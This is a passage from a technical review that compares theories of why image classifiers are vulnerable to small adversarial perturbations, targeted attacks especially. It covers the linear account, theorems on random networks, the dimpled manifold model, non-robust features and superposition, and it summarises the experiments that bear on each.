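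The resolution experiments by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues can be used to compare the three predictions for targeted attacks. Going from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels multiplies the number of values by 39. The MSE of a targeted attack should then stay constant if Tanay and Griffin are right, fall by a factor of 39 at the √n rate, and fall by a factor of about 1,500 at the original rate. The measured average fell by a factor of 26 on VegSeed, 19 on ResynthDB and 7.5 on Food-30, all between the first two predictions. Most of the networks were adversarially trained, which may explain why the MSE fell less than the √n rate predicts.

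Another part of the objection is harder to answer. Tanay and Griffin constructed images whose left half is noise and whose right half is either black or white. A linear classifier learned to give the left half no weight and the right half even weight. To change its label, an attacker has to shift the whole right half past mid-grey, which anyone can see. The distance formula is still correct, but the distance is large, so linearity does not guarantee that small changes work. The gradient must also have a large component along patterns that ordinary images hardly contain, and the linear account doesn't explain why training would produce such a gradient.

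### One step on an untrained network

A network with random weights has such a gradient even without training. For random networks with a single output whose sign gives one of two labels, a series of theorems shows that one small step along the gradient is enough to change the label.

Daniely and Shacham (2020) proved the first of them in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*. Their result covers fully connected ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. Following the gradient from almost any input x flips the sign of the output after a distance of roughly ‖x‖/√d, up to a logarithmic factor, where d is the number of input values. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, 1/√d is about 0.26%.

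Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, showed that a single step suffices for much wider two-layer networks. The nearest adversarial examples lie at distances much shorter than the length of the image vector, and over such distances the gradient barely changes, so the network is almost linear. Over distances comparable to that length, the output can vary in complicated ways. Montanari and Wu then removed the limit on width and extended the result to deeper fully connected networks and a broad range of activation functions, the nonlinear functions that units apply to their inputs. Their proof needs the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, rather than in every direction around the image.

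Convolutional networks took longer to analyze because they reuse the same weights at every position in the image. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) proved that they have adversarial examples too, but did not show that these exist at the shortest possible distance or give a way to find them. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) did both. For a fixed image, with probability at least 0.95 over the random weights, one gradient step of constant length flips the sign of the output, and that length doesn't depend on the size of the image. For an image with few values near zero, the length is again of order ‖x‖/√d. This is essentially the shortest distance possible, because even a single random weight vector typically has a component of that size along x, which the attacker has to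 cancel.

The proof combines three facts, each of which holds with high probability:

1. The output is small. Its size is at most some constant a, because the random weights keep signals from growing and many terms in the final sum cancel.
2. The gradient is large. Its length is at least some constant C. Each layer weakens a signal by at most a constant factor, and the number of layers is fixed.
3. The gradient is stable. Anywhere within a distance of 2a/C from the image, it differs from its original value by at most C/3. The gradient is spread over so many values that no single entry is large, which limits how much it can change when the units respond differently.

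Suppose the output is positive. The gradient's length is at least C − C/3 = 2C/3 everywhere within this distance. Following it downhill for a distance of 2a/C therefore lowers the output by at least (2a/C) · (2C/3) = 4a/3. Since the output was at most a, it ends at −a/3 or below, and the label flips. The full proof shows that a single straight step also flips the label.

To prove that the gradient is stable, Daniely and Mehalel had to bound how much a convolutional layer can amplify its input. They split the input into waves of different frequencies. A convolution acts on each frequency separately, so they could bound the amplification at each frequency and combine the bounds.

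The theorem describes how the distance scales with image size, but its bound is too loose to be much use for an actual photograph. Even with one layer and the most favourable activation function, the constants in the proof allow a step of almost 15,000, while a 224 × 224 colour image with values between 0 and 1 has a length of at most 388. In a typical random network, the output and the gradient are both of order 1, so the real step would be far shorter than the bound.

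The proof also requires a smooth activation function, which excludes the ReLU, though Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas work for ReLU networks. The number of layers must be constant, and each layer can't be much wider than the one before it. The weights must be random, whereas an attacker faces a trained network. Bubeck and colleagues note that adversarial training can make networks somewhat resistant to one-step attacks.

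None of these theorems covers a choice among many target classes, but an extension seems plausible, though unproven. If each class has its own random final layer, the difference between two logits is the output of a random network of the same kind, so one step should let the target logit overtake the source logit. The gradients of different logits would also be nearly at right angles, as in the idealised linear case, so raising the target logit would hardly raise the others. The gap to close would grow slowly with the number of classes, since the typical difference between the highest and lowest of 1,000 independent random scores is only about twice that for ten. But a 95% guarantee for one pair of classes doesn't ensure that the target logit exceeds all 999 others at once, so a proof would need a stronger bound.

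### Which target class is closest

If a trained network is nearly linear around an image, its logits and gradients should predict which target classes are easy to reach. Melamed and colleagues describe the gap between two logits as the distance to cover and the length of the difference between their gradients as the speed. The L2 change needed to reach class t is then approximately

(Z_s(x) − Z_t(x)) / ‖∇Z_s(x) − ∇Z_t(x)‖₂

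The class with the second-highest logit isn't always the closest. Suppose the logit for "dog" is 2 below that for "cat", with a gradient difference of 0.5, and the logit for "guacamole" is 6 below, with a gradient difference of 3. The predicted distances are 4 for dog and 2 for guacamole, so guacamole is the easier target if no other class has a higher logit at that point.

*Neural Expansion* (2026) derives a version of the distance formula that stays exact for nonlinear networks. For a fixed direction, it adds a correction to the logit gap for how far the scores have departed from their linear predictions when the image reaches the boundary. If the gap is 6 and the correction is 1, the distance is one sixth longer than predicted. The predicted ranking of targets is therefore reliable only when the corrections are small compared with the differences between classes.

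MALT, the attack by Melamed and colleagues, uses the ranking to decide which targets to try:

1. Take the 100 classes with the highest logits after the source class.
2. Compute the logit gap divided by the gradient difference for each.
3. Run a targeted attack on the nine classes with the smallest results, using a version of PGD, and stop at the first success.

AutoAttack, a standard test of robustness, combines untargeted attacks with targeted ones that try the nine classes with the highest logits. On five adversarially trained ImageNet networks, with changes limited to 4 levels per value, MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did and a few more. On Swin-L, for example, 59.84% of the images kept their correct label under MALT and 59.90% under AutoAttack. MALT was also about five times as fast as AutoAttack on ImageNet and about three and a half times as fast on CIFAR-100.

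MALT's speed is weak evidence for the linear account, because most of the speedup comes from leaving out AutoAttack's other methods. One of those methods uses 5,000 of AutoAttack's 9,727 passes through the network. MALT's extra successes are better evidence, because some are on classes that a ranking by logits would have put far down the list. In two examples, the classes had the 18th and 52nd highest logits. Successful targets were also more concentrated at the top of MALT's ranking than at the top of the ranking by logits. But the differences in success rate are very small. A difference of 0.06 percentage points on ImageNet is three of the 5,000 test images, and there was no difference on one of the four CIFAR-100 networks.

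MALT's formula also doesn't match its tests. It divides by the L2 norm of the gradient difference, but the tests limited the largest change to any one input value, and under the linear account that limit requires the L1 norm. The ranking may work anyway because the two norms tend to rise and fall together. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the average L1 and L2 norms were almost exactly proportional across networks trained in different ways on images of the same size.

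MALT tries at most the nine classes ranked nearest and stops once one of them works. Its results support using gradients to find an easy target, but they don't measure how well the formula predicts the distance to a class chosen in advance.

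## Fourth view: training puts the decision boundary next to the images

Shamir and colleagues proposed the dimpled manifold model in 2021 to explain why training would give a network the steep gradients that the linear account requires. They revised it in 2022. The model is separate from the 2019 argument about the number of classes, which Shamir also worked on.

The model starts from the observation that natural images fill only a thin part of the input space, called the image manifold. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so describing a photograph takes far fewer than n numbers. Around any image, the manifold has only k dimensions, where k may be ten to a hundred times smaller than n. All training and test images lie on the manifold or very near it, so a network can classify them all correctly regardless of how it labels the rest of the space.

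### A sheet of red and blue points

Shamir and colleagues illustrate the model with a flat, horizontal sheet halfway up a cube. Clusters of red and blue points cover the sheet like the squares of a chessboard, and a network has to learn their colours. When the researchers trained a small ReLU network on such points, the decision boundary lay almost flat against the whole sheet, dipping slightly below the red clusters and rising slightly above the blue ones. It did not form the vertical walls between clusters that one would expect.

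A red point on this sheet is far from the nearest blue point, but the region that the classifier labels "blue" begins just beneath it. An attack moves the point straight down across the boundary, into a region that contained no training points.

Shamir and colleagues divide training into two phases. In the clinging phase, which is usually fast, the decision boundary moves close to the manifold. Suppose the boundary starts well above part of the manifold, and the classifier labels points above the boundary "red" and points below it "blue". The blue clusters already have the right label, so only the red clusters cause errors, and correcting them pushes the boundary down. If the boundary starts below the manifold, errors on the blue clusters push it up. In the slower dimpling phase, the boundary bends a little around each cluster so that the cluster is on the correct side. Shamir and colleagues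 compare this to shaping a thin sheet of metal with many small hammer blows.

A simple formula shows how the height of the dimples depends on the gradient. Let u be a position on the sheet, z the height in the cube, and

score = h(u) + a · (z − 0.5)

The network outputs "red" when the score is positive. If h is +1 at the red clusters and −1 at the blue ones, the network labels every cluster correctly for any value of a. With a = 0, the boundary consists of vertical walls. With a = 20, the boundary passes 1/20 = 0.05 below each red cluster and 0.05 above each blue one.

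Every training point has z = 0.5, so a has no effect on the training loss, and the data alone don't favour either boundary. Shamir and colleagues argue that a steep vertical gradient makes training easier because the boundary then needs only gentle bends. This argument isn't fully convincing, because h still has to change between +1 and −1 across the sheet, however steep the vertical gradient is.

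### Why the change is tiny and looks like noise

If a network has steep gradients perpendicular to the manifold, small changes are enough to fool it, because a short step off the manifold changes the score as much as a long step along it.

The model also explains why the change doesn't look like the target. The direction from a cat photograph to real guacamole photographs runs roughly along the manifold, but the attack moves at right angles to it, so it doesn't add anything green and mushy to the cat. A random unit vector at right angles to a given direction has n entries, each about 1/√n in size, which looks like faint noise.

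Perturbations look noisy partly because of the choice of norm, as Shamir and colleagues note in an appendix. L-infinity attacks usually use only the sign of the gradient, so background pixels change as much as the important ones. L2 attacks keep the relative sizes of the gradient's components, and their perturbations tend to follow the outline of the object.

As for how a cat can have guacamole nearby, the model's answer is that the nearby point is not a picture of guacamole. Real cats and real guacamole lie far apart on the manifold. Above and below it are vast regions of "pseudo-images" that the network labels "cat" or "guacamole" even though they don't look like either. (Shamir and colleagues also use the model to explain adversarial training, which in their view deepens the dimples, and an experiment in which networks learn from mislabelled adversarial images.)

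### From two classes to a thousand

The cube has only one direction off the sheet, so there is no obvious place for a third class. Shamir and colleagues describe the model for two classes and only briefly extend it to more. With more classes, each pair has its own boundary, and the "up" and "down" directions of one boundary are roughly perpendicular to those of any other. An attacker could then pick the target class by choosing which direction to move the image.

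The "up" directions of boundaries that share a class can't all be perpendicular. The boundary between cat and guacamole lies where their logits are equal, so its "up" direction is the difference between the two logits' gradients. Even if the gradients of all the logits are equally long and perpendicular to one another, the cat–guacamole and cat–dog directions are only 60 degrees apart. A thousand classes also form 499,500 pairs, but a space of 150,528 dimensions can contain at most 150,528 mutually perpendicular directions.

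Being able to target any class requires less than this, however. Each class only needs its own steep direction off the manifold, along which its logit rises and the others stay roughly the same. A thousand such directions would easily fit in the input space. Paiton and colleagues' untargeted search in 50 perpendicular directions suggests that many directions lead out of the original class, though not necessarily one to every other class.

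The two-phase story gives a reason for a decision boundary near each image, but not for a boundary with each of the other 999 classes. In that story, the boundary moves because the network makes errors. A network soon stops confusing cats with guacamole, so its errors don't explain why training would leave a guacamole region next to every cat. Shamir and colleagues did not measure the distance to every class either, since their tests stopped as soon as the label changed. As it stands, the model explains untargeted attacks much better than targeted ones.

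### The boundary during training

In two or three dimensions, one can draw the boundary after every epoch (a full pass through the training data) and watch it approach the points and then bend around them. Photographs have too many dimensions for this, so Shamir and colleagues measured the average distance from CIFAR-10 test images to the boundary while they trained a ResNet50. The distance was small at the start, dropped quickly in the first few epochs, and then fluctuated without falling further, which fits the two phases.

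Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) found a different sequence in an earlier study, *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*. They used the DeepFool attack to estimate the distance to the decision boundary for 1,000 training and 1,000 test images after each epoch. In a convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), the images were very close to the boundary before training. The distance jumped after the first epoch and then fell, quickly at first and then more slowly. It kept falling even when the error rate had almost stopped improving. In a network for MNIST, the distance also fell slightly after the first epoch.

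Both studies found that ordinary training ends with the boundary close to the images, but their results differ on how it gets there. The initial jump in average distance on Fashion-MNIST is the opposite of what a clinging phase would produce, and the long decline afterwards doesn't look like a phase in which the boundary only bends. The studies used different networks and images, so neither result refutes the other. Average distance is also an indirect test of the model, because it doesn't show whether the boundary follows the manifold between the images.

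### Attacks on and off the manifold

To compare attacks along the manifold with attacks away from it, Shamir and colleagues first had to estimate where the manifold is. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code of k numbers and then rebuilds the image from the code. The procedure for each image was:

1. Compress the image and rebuild it.
2. Change each of the k numbers in the code slightly, one at a time, and rebuild the image again.
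3. Record how each rebuilt image differs from the one in step 1. Together, these differences span a flat approximation of the manifold around the image.

They then ran three versions of PGD. The unrestricted version could move in any direction. The on-manifold version kept only the part of each step that lay in the flat approximation, and the off-manifold version removed that part.

On-manifold changes were often meaningful to a viewer, such as closing the top of a 7 to make a 9 or reshaping a plane's wings and head to resemble a bird's. Off-manifold changes looked like noise around the object. The appendix of *The Dimpled Manifold Model* gives the mean L2 distances. The table's last two columns compare the on-manifold distance with the distance expected if the manifold had nothing to do with the attack.

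| Images | k out of n | Unrestricted | Off-manifold | On-manifold | On-manifold ÷ unrestricted | Expected for a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 3.68 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 0.30 | 0.305 | 1.87 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 0.149 | 0.152 | 0.849 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

Keeping an attack off the manifold hardly affected the length of the change it needed, while confining it to the manifold made that change about four to six times as long. This supports the model less strongly than it first appears to, because any attack confined to k of n dimensions can use only part of the gradient and so has to go further. If the network is nearly linear over such short distances, a random subspace contains about √(k/n) of the gradient's length, so the attack has to go √(n/k) times as far. The measured ratios are close to this figure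 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and about half of it on MNIST.

Shamir and colleagues similarly compared the direction of unrestricted perturbations with random directions. CIFAR-10 was the only dataset where the perturbations pointed away from the manifold more than random vectors would. The on-manifold part of the perturbation contributed 8% of the change in logits on MNIST, 4% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet. The expected figures for a random direction are about 2%, 4% and 2%.

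These results therefore show that networks respond to changes off the manifold, but not that they are especially steep there. If a network responded only to changes along the manifold, an unrestricted attack would gain nothing from leaving it, and the ratio would be 1. Per dimension, the networks were roughly as sensitive off the manifold as on it, but there are far more dimensions off it.

But some off-manifold directions are more useful to an attacker than others. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) uses the network's weights to calculate a small set of directions around each image. Removing these directions from the perturbations cut the attack's success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 25.42%. This fits the view that an attacker needs to move in particular directions, not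 just off the manifold.

### How well the autoencoder locates the manifold

The autoencoder only roughly approximates the manifold. On average, the rebuilt images were 2.1 away from the originals on MNIST, 7.88 on CIFAR-10 and 38.8 on ImageNet. The ImageNet attack moved a photograph by 0.149, so the estimated manifold was about 260 times as far from the photograph as the adversarial example was. (The mean squared errors in the same appendix imply much smaller distances, but the ImageNet distance is still 3.9.) Shamir and colleagues assume that the manifold has the same orientation at the photograph as at its rebuilt version, which is hard to justify at this distance.

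An autoencoder also tends to lose fine detail, so some changes that count as off-manifold may just be changes in texture, which real photographs contain. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Shamir and colleagues trained the autoencoders on just two classes each and tested only images from those classes.

The ImageNet distances are also a problem for the model, in which the nearest image of another class along the manifold should be far away and look different. An on-manifold change of 0.849 is a root mean square change of about half a brightness level, which Shamir and colleagues acknowledge is too small to see. Either the autoencoder's manifold is not the real one, or the boundary is very close to the images even along the manifold.

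*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) supports the second possibility. It approximates the manifold in two ways, finds that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones, and concludes that leaving the manifold may not fully explain adversarial examples. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) describes the question as very hard to settle for natural images, so it introduces artificial drawings whose manifold is known. It also notes that defences based on the off-manifold idea have a poor record.

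Yannic Kilcher, who explains machine-learning papers on YouTube, disagreed with the model in a 2021 video about its first version and discussed a "stretchy feature model" as an alternative.

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, may give better estimates of the manifold. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) use one this way in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*. When there is very little noise, the model's correction to an image points towards the manifold, so many such corrections can be used to find the directions that lead off it. Repeating the attacks with these directions would test the dimpled manifold model more fairly.

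### Networks trained on flat data

Theory avoids this problem by assuming that the manifold is a flat subspace whose position is known. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, study a two-layer network with two labels and train only its first layer. Each unit in this layer has a weight vector with one entry per input value. They show that the network stays sensitive to directions that never occur in the data:

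1. Each training step adds multiples of the training images to a unit's weight vector.
2. All the training images lie in the subspace, so the added part does too.
3. The part of the weight vector perpendicular to the subspace therefore keeps its random starting value.
4. These random parts add up to a large gradient off the subspace.

With high probability, the gradient perpendicular to the subspace has a length of at least

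√( kℓ / (2md) )

Here k is the number of active units (those with a positive input), m the total number of units, d the number of input values and ℓ the number of dimensions off the subspace. If half the units are active and 90% of the dimensions are off the subspace, the length is at least 0.47. This bound doesn't depend on the size of the image, whereas the length of an image vector grows with √d. So for images near the network's decision threshold, the change needed is tiny compared with the image.

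Melamed and colleagues also prove that one direction off the subspace works for every image of a given label, and only the length of the step depends on the image. The proof requires many more off-subspace dimensions than hidden units. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values, it covers networks with at most eight hidden units. They attribute this restriction to their method of proof.

In this explanation, the steep gradient is left over from the random starting weights, which training on flat data never corrects. Shamir and colleagues instead say that the gradient develops because it makes training easier. As in untrained networks, the leftover gradients of different classes would probably be nearly perpendicular, which could give each class its own steep direction. However, Melamed and colleagues consider only two classes.

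Leftover weights should also be easy to remove. Melamed and colleagues show that smaller starting weights reduce the off-subspace gradient, as does L2 regularisation, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. After T steps with learning rate η and regularisation strength λ, the leftover part is (1 − ηλ)ᵀ times its original size. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, less than 1% remains after 100,000 steps. In their experiments on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions, smaller starting weights made off-subspace attacks harder but barely affected attacks within the subspace.

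Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, argue that the leftover weights are not the main cause, because their influence fades if training continues long enough. In their theory, the data form clusters, and each cluster is shifted slightly off the subspace in a random direction, so training does change the off-subspace weights. For ordinary images, these weights only add a constant to each unit's input, but an attacker can exploit them. The sheet in the cube is similar because it lies at height 0.5 instead of passing through the origin. In their simulations, smaller starting weights and regularisation helped only slightly.

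Haldar and colleagues prove an upper limit on the change needed to fool a network. As the number of off-manifold dimensions grows, the limit on the largest change to a single value shrinks towards zero, while the limit on the L2 length of the whole change levels off. To test this, they added grey borders to MNIST digits, which adds dimensions but no information, and the networks became easier to fool. Networks that distinguished dogs from churches also became easier to fool as the resolution rose from 64 × 64 to 320 × 320, although the estimated dimension of the manifold barely changed. The linear account predicts the same trend with resolution, so the second experiment isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

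Evidence against a general tendency to leave steep gradients off the manifold predates the dimpled manifold model. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) removed the fine detail from all CIFAR-10 training images, keeping only a quarter of the frequency components. The training images then lay in a known subspace, so no autoencoder was needed. After training, the network's decision boundary was far from the images in the empty directions. If training had left steep gradients there, tiny changes in fine detail should have fooled the network. Training an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on the filtered images for a few more epochs also moved its boundary far away in those directions.

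The type of network may explain the difference from the theory. Melamed and colleagues' network has a separate weight for every pixel, so training leaves some combinations of weights unchanged. A convolutional network uses the same small filters across the whole image, and training on even smooth images probably changes most of the filter weights. *Gradient Descent Robustly Learns the Intrinsic Dimension of Data* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) proves for a simplified kind of image that convolutional networks can learn the dimension of the clean images despite strong background noise.

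Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that networks form boundaries only along directions that help to distinguish the training classes. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) describes how such directions could lie off the manifold, which here means the directions in which the data vary most. If two classes overlap on the manifold, a network can separate them only by small differences in the remaining directions. Training makes slow progress along directions with so little variation, so it tends to stop while the boundary is still too close to the images. The network is then sensitive to off-manifold directions because they contain real information about the classes, without which it could not separate them.

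## Fifth view: the attack uses features the network has learned

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that networks form boundaries only along directions that help to tell the classes apart. If so, an attack has to change something the network has learned to use. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) base their whole explanation on this idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that images contain patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change can reverse, and that networks rely on them. People can't see these patterns, but training only for accuracy does not favor ears or a tail over any other pattern that predicts "cat" equally well.

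A related explanation is that features must overlap if a layer represents more of them than it has dimensions, so an attacker can raise one feature by changing many others slightly.

### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as how furry the image looks. They scale each feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, they distinguish:

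- Useful features, which correlate with the label: the average of y · f(x) is at least some ρ > 0.
- Robust features, which stay useful under attack: the average of min_δ y · f(x + δ), the worst result the attacker can achieve, is at least some γ > 0.
- Useful, non-robust features, which clearly correlate with the label on ordinary images but lose or reverse that correlation under attack.

In an invented example, each image consists of two numbers. In class +1 the first number averages 1 and the second 0.1, and in class −1 they average −1 and −0.1. They vary independently around these averages, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.05. Either number alone identifies the class in 97.7% of images, so the two are equally useful. Each has a correlation of ρ = 0.89 with the class. If an attacker moves each image by a distance of 0.2, the first number's correlation falls to 0.72, but the second's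 reverses to −0.89.

The most accurate classifier uses both numbers, weighting each by its average divided by its variance. This gives weights of 4 and 40 and an error rate of 0.23%, compared with 2.3% for the first number alone. An average image of class +1 scores 4 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 8, and the gradient has a length of √(4² + 40²) ≈ 40.2, so the image is 8 / 40.2 ≈ 0.2 from the boundary. If the classifier used the first number alone, the distance would be 1. Adding the fragile number therefore reduces errors on ordinary images but lets a change one-fifth as large fool the classifier.

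Tanay and Griffin's objection to the linear account left open why training would give a network a large gradient along patterns that are faint in ordinary images. In the example, training does so because those patterns improve accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues prove a general version of this for two normally distributed classes. The classifier measures distance relative to how much the data vary in each direction, while the attacker's change is measured in ordinary Euclidean distance, and this mismatch makes the classifier vulnerable. For a given total amount of variation, the vulnerability is smallest when the data vary equally in all directions.

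### What a targeted attack changes

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for two classes but say that the definitions extend easily to more. When an attacker alters an image of a cat so that the network labels it "guacamole" with high confidence, the robust features still point to "cat", since a person still sees a cat. Some of the non-robust features must therefore now point to "guacamole". Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, describe this as injecting non-robust features of another class into the image, although they doubt that such features are as useful as Ilyas and colleagues believe.

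This view would explain why the attacker can choose the label. A network that recognises guacamole has learned patterns for guacamole, and an attacker can add the faint ones to any photograph. The view doesn't predict how much harder it is to produce a chosen label than any wrong label. That would depend on how fragile the patterns for each class are, which could differ a lot. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, attacks aimed at "bicycle" transferred far more often than attacks aimed at "road", which suggests such a difference.

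This view would also explain why perturbations transfer between networks. Networks trained on similar images probably learn similar fragile patterns, so a change that adds one of these patterns should affect all of those networks.

The definition of a useful, non-robust feature is broad enough to include a robust feature mixed with a faint pattern unrelated to the label. For example, the sum of ear shape and such a pattern still correlates with the label, but an attacker can reverse that correlation. The sum therefore counts as useful and non-robust, even though the faint pattern carries no information about the label. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that such mixtures could not explain another of their results, in which networks trained on perturbed images with the attacker's labels classified ordinary images well.

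Proponents of this view don't claim that it explains every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for those that exploit a blind spot in one particular set of weights without adding or removing any feature of the data.

### Training on robust features only

If fragile patterns cause the vulnerability, a network that never sees them during training should be harder to fool. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10:

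1. Train a network adversarially, so that it relies mostly on robust features.
2. For each training image, take a different training image at random and alter it until the robust network's last layer responds to it as it does to the original.
3. Give the altered image the original's label.
4. Train a new network on the altered images in the ordinary way.

Because the starting image in step 2 is random, anything in it that the robust network does not use should be unrelated to the label. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in step 1. The table shows how many test images each network labelled correctly.

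| Training | Ordinary images | Attacked, L2 up to 0.25 | Attacked, L2 up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, on images built with the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on images built with the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.5% to 48.2%, and networks of other designs gave similar results. Much of the vulnerability therefore comes from the data. But the new network is still much easier to fool than the adversarially trained one, and its robustness comes from the adversarial training in step 1. These tests counted any wrong label as a successful attack, so they don't show whether some target classes remained easy to reach.

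### More features than dimensions

Elimadi (2026) notes in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* that Ilyas and colleagues describe what a network picks up from an image, but not how it represents this internally. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside networks, offers a possible answer.

Many features seem to correspond to directions in a layer's activations. Let feature i have the direction v_i, a vector of length 1, and let a_i be the strength with which it is present in the image. The layer's activations are then h = Σ a_i v_i. To read off feature j, the next layer takes the component of h along v_j:

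v_j · h = a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (v_j · v_i)

The first term is the feature itself, and the sum is interference from all the other features. If the directions are perpendicular, every product v_j · v_i is zero and there is no interference. But a layer with d dimensions can hold at most d perpendicular directions, so if it represents more than d features, some of their directions can't be perpendicular.

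In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) define superposition as storing features in this way while still being able to recover them. Recovery works because most features are absent from any given image, so most terms of the sum are zero. A ReLU with a negative bias can remove the little interference that remains.

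Overlap is unavoidable in the last layer of some common networks. ResNet-18, for example, computes the scores of ImageNet's 1,000 classes from only 512 numbers.

### How weak overlaps add up

Suppose a layer stores 401 features in 200 dimensions, and the guacamole feature overlaps with each of the other 400 by either +0.05 or −0.05. This is about as little overlap as that many features can have in 200 dimensions. This invented example illustrates how much the signs of the overlaps matter.

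| Input | Other features | Interference with guacamole |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 10 present at strength 1 | about ±0.16 |
| Random change | all 400 shifted by 0.05, signs random | about ±0.05 |
| Attack | all 400 shifted by 0.05, signs matched to the overlaps | +1.0 |

In the attack, each feature contributes only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Because all 400 contributions have the same sign, they add up to 1.0, as if guacamole were fully present. A bias of −0.5 would remove the interference in the first two rows, but not in the third.

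No single feature changes much, which may be why such a change doesn't look like guacamole. But the attack's Euclidean length is 0.05 × √400 = 1, the same as raising the guacamole feature itself from 0 to 1. The shortest attack combines the two methods and has a length of 0.71. In general, if M features are spread evenly over d dimensions, superposition shortens the required change by a factor of √(M/d), so halving the distance takes four features per dimension.

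Superposition in a single layer therefore doesn't make the change tiny. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that the effect compounds, because an attacker can use the overlaps in each layer to pass slightly wrong features to the next. This is plausible for a deep network, but the best evidence comes from toy models with only one layer of overlapping features.

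### Changing superposition in toy models

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) introduced this idea, using small models trained to compress a list of feature values x into fewer numbers and then rebuild it as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Without superposition, the first row of WᵀW is (1, 0, 0, 0, …), so only the first feature affects the first output. With superposition, features share dimensions and the row looks more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), so an attacker can also change the first output through the other features. More training data doesn't remove these entries, because sharing dimensions is the best solution when features are rare.

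Elhage and colleagues attacked the models with changes up to 10% as long as the average input. As superposition formed, the models became more than three times as vulnerable, and their vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. This is expected from the √(M/d) rule, because the models' error is measured as a squared distance. The researchers were reluctant to guess how much superposition matters to the vulnerability of real networks, and they found other explanations for it compelling.

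Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment. They trained 30 models with 100 features and 20 hidden units, and varied how often each feature was present, from always to one time in ten. Rarer features led to more superposition, and more superposition made the models easier to attack. With the attack used by Elhage and colleagues, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. With a gradient attack the trend was similar, except for a dip in vulnerability where the features were arranged in opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis don't explain the dip. It may occur because each feature in such a pair overlaps with only one other, so the attacker can't combine many weak overlaps.

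Making features rarer also changes the test data, which could itself affect vulnerability, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should work against the trend they found. They also reversed the experiment by training models on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs, which changes superposition without changing how often features occur. These models stored fewer features per dimension and were harder to attack than the ordinary models, whose features interfered with one another about twice as much on average. Some of the adversarially trained models were even more robust than their features per dimension would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter too.

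Elimadi used the same kind of model to connect superposition with non-robust features. Of the 100 features, 30 were strong. The other 70 were weak, with values 30 times smaller, and represented non-robust features. Ordinary models kept all 100 features at the two highest levels of sparsity tested. Adversarially trained models dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every level, and with fewer features to store, they had less superposition.

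The choice of values largely explains this result. At the highest sparsity, the attack was about five times as large as a weak feature's value, so it could drown out any weak feature. Elimadi also cautions that a model trained to rebuild its input is only a rough stand-in for an image classifier. The same is true of all these toy models. They have no classes, so they show that interference can make errors larger, but not that an attacker can choose a label.

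### The best perturbation from one class to another

Stevinson and colleagues used a toy model that does have classes. Each input value counts as evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. A linear encoder E compresses the input x to h = Ex, which has fewer dimensions than there are classes. Each class c gets the score z_c = w_c · h. The true label of any altered input is easy to compute, so they count an attack as successful only if it changes the network's label without changing the true one.

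Their Proposition 1 gives the change of length at most ε that does most to raise class k relative to class j. The derivation is short:

1. The difference between the two scores is z_k − z_j = (w_k − w_j) · Ex.
2. Adding δ to the input changes this difference by (w_k − w_j) · Eδ, whatever x is.
3. This equals g · δ, where g = Eᵀ(w_k − w_j).
4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, g · δ is at most ‖g‖ ‖δ‖, and it reaches this value only when δ points in the same direction as g.

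The best perturbation is therefore

δ = ε · Eᵀ(w_k − w_j) / ‖Eᵀ(w_k − w_j)‖

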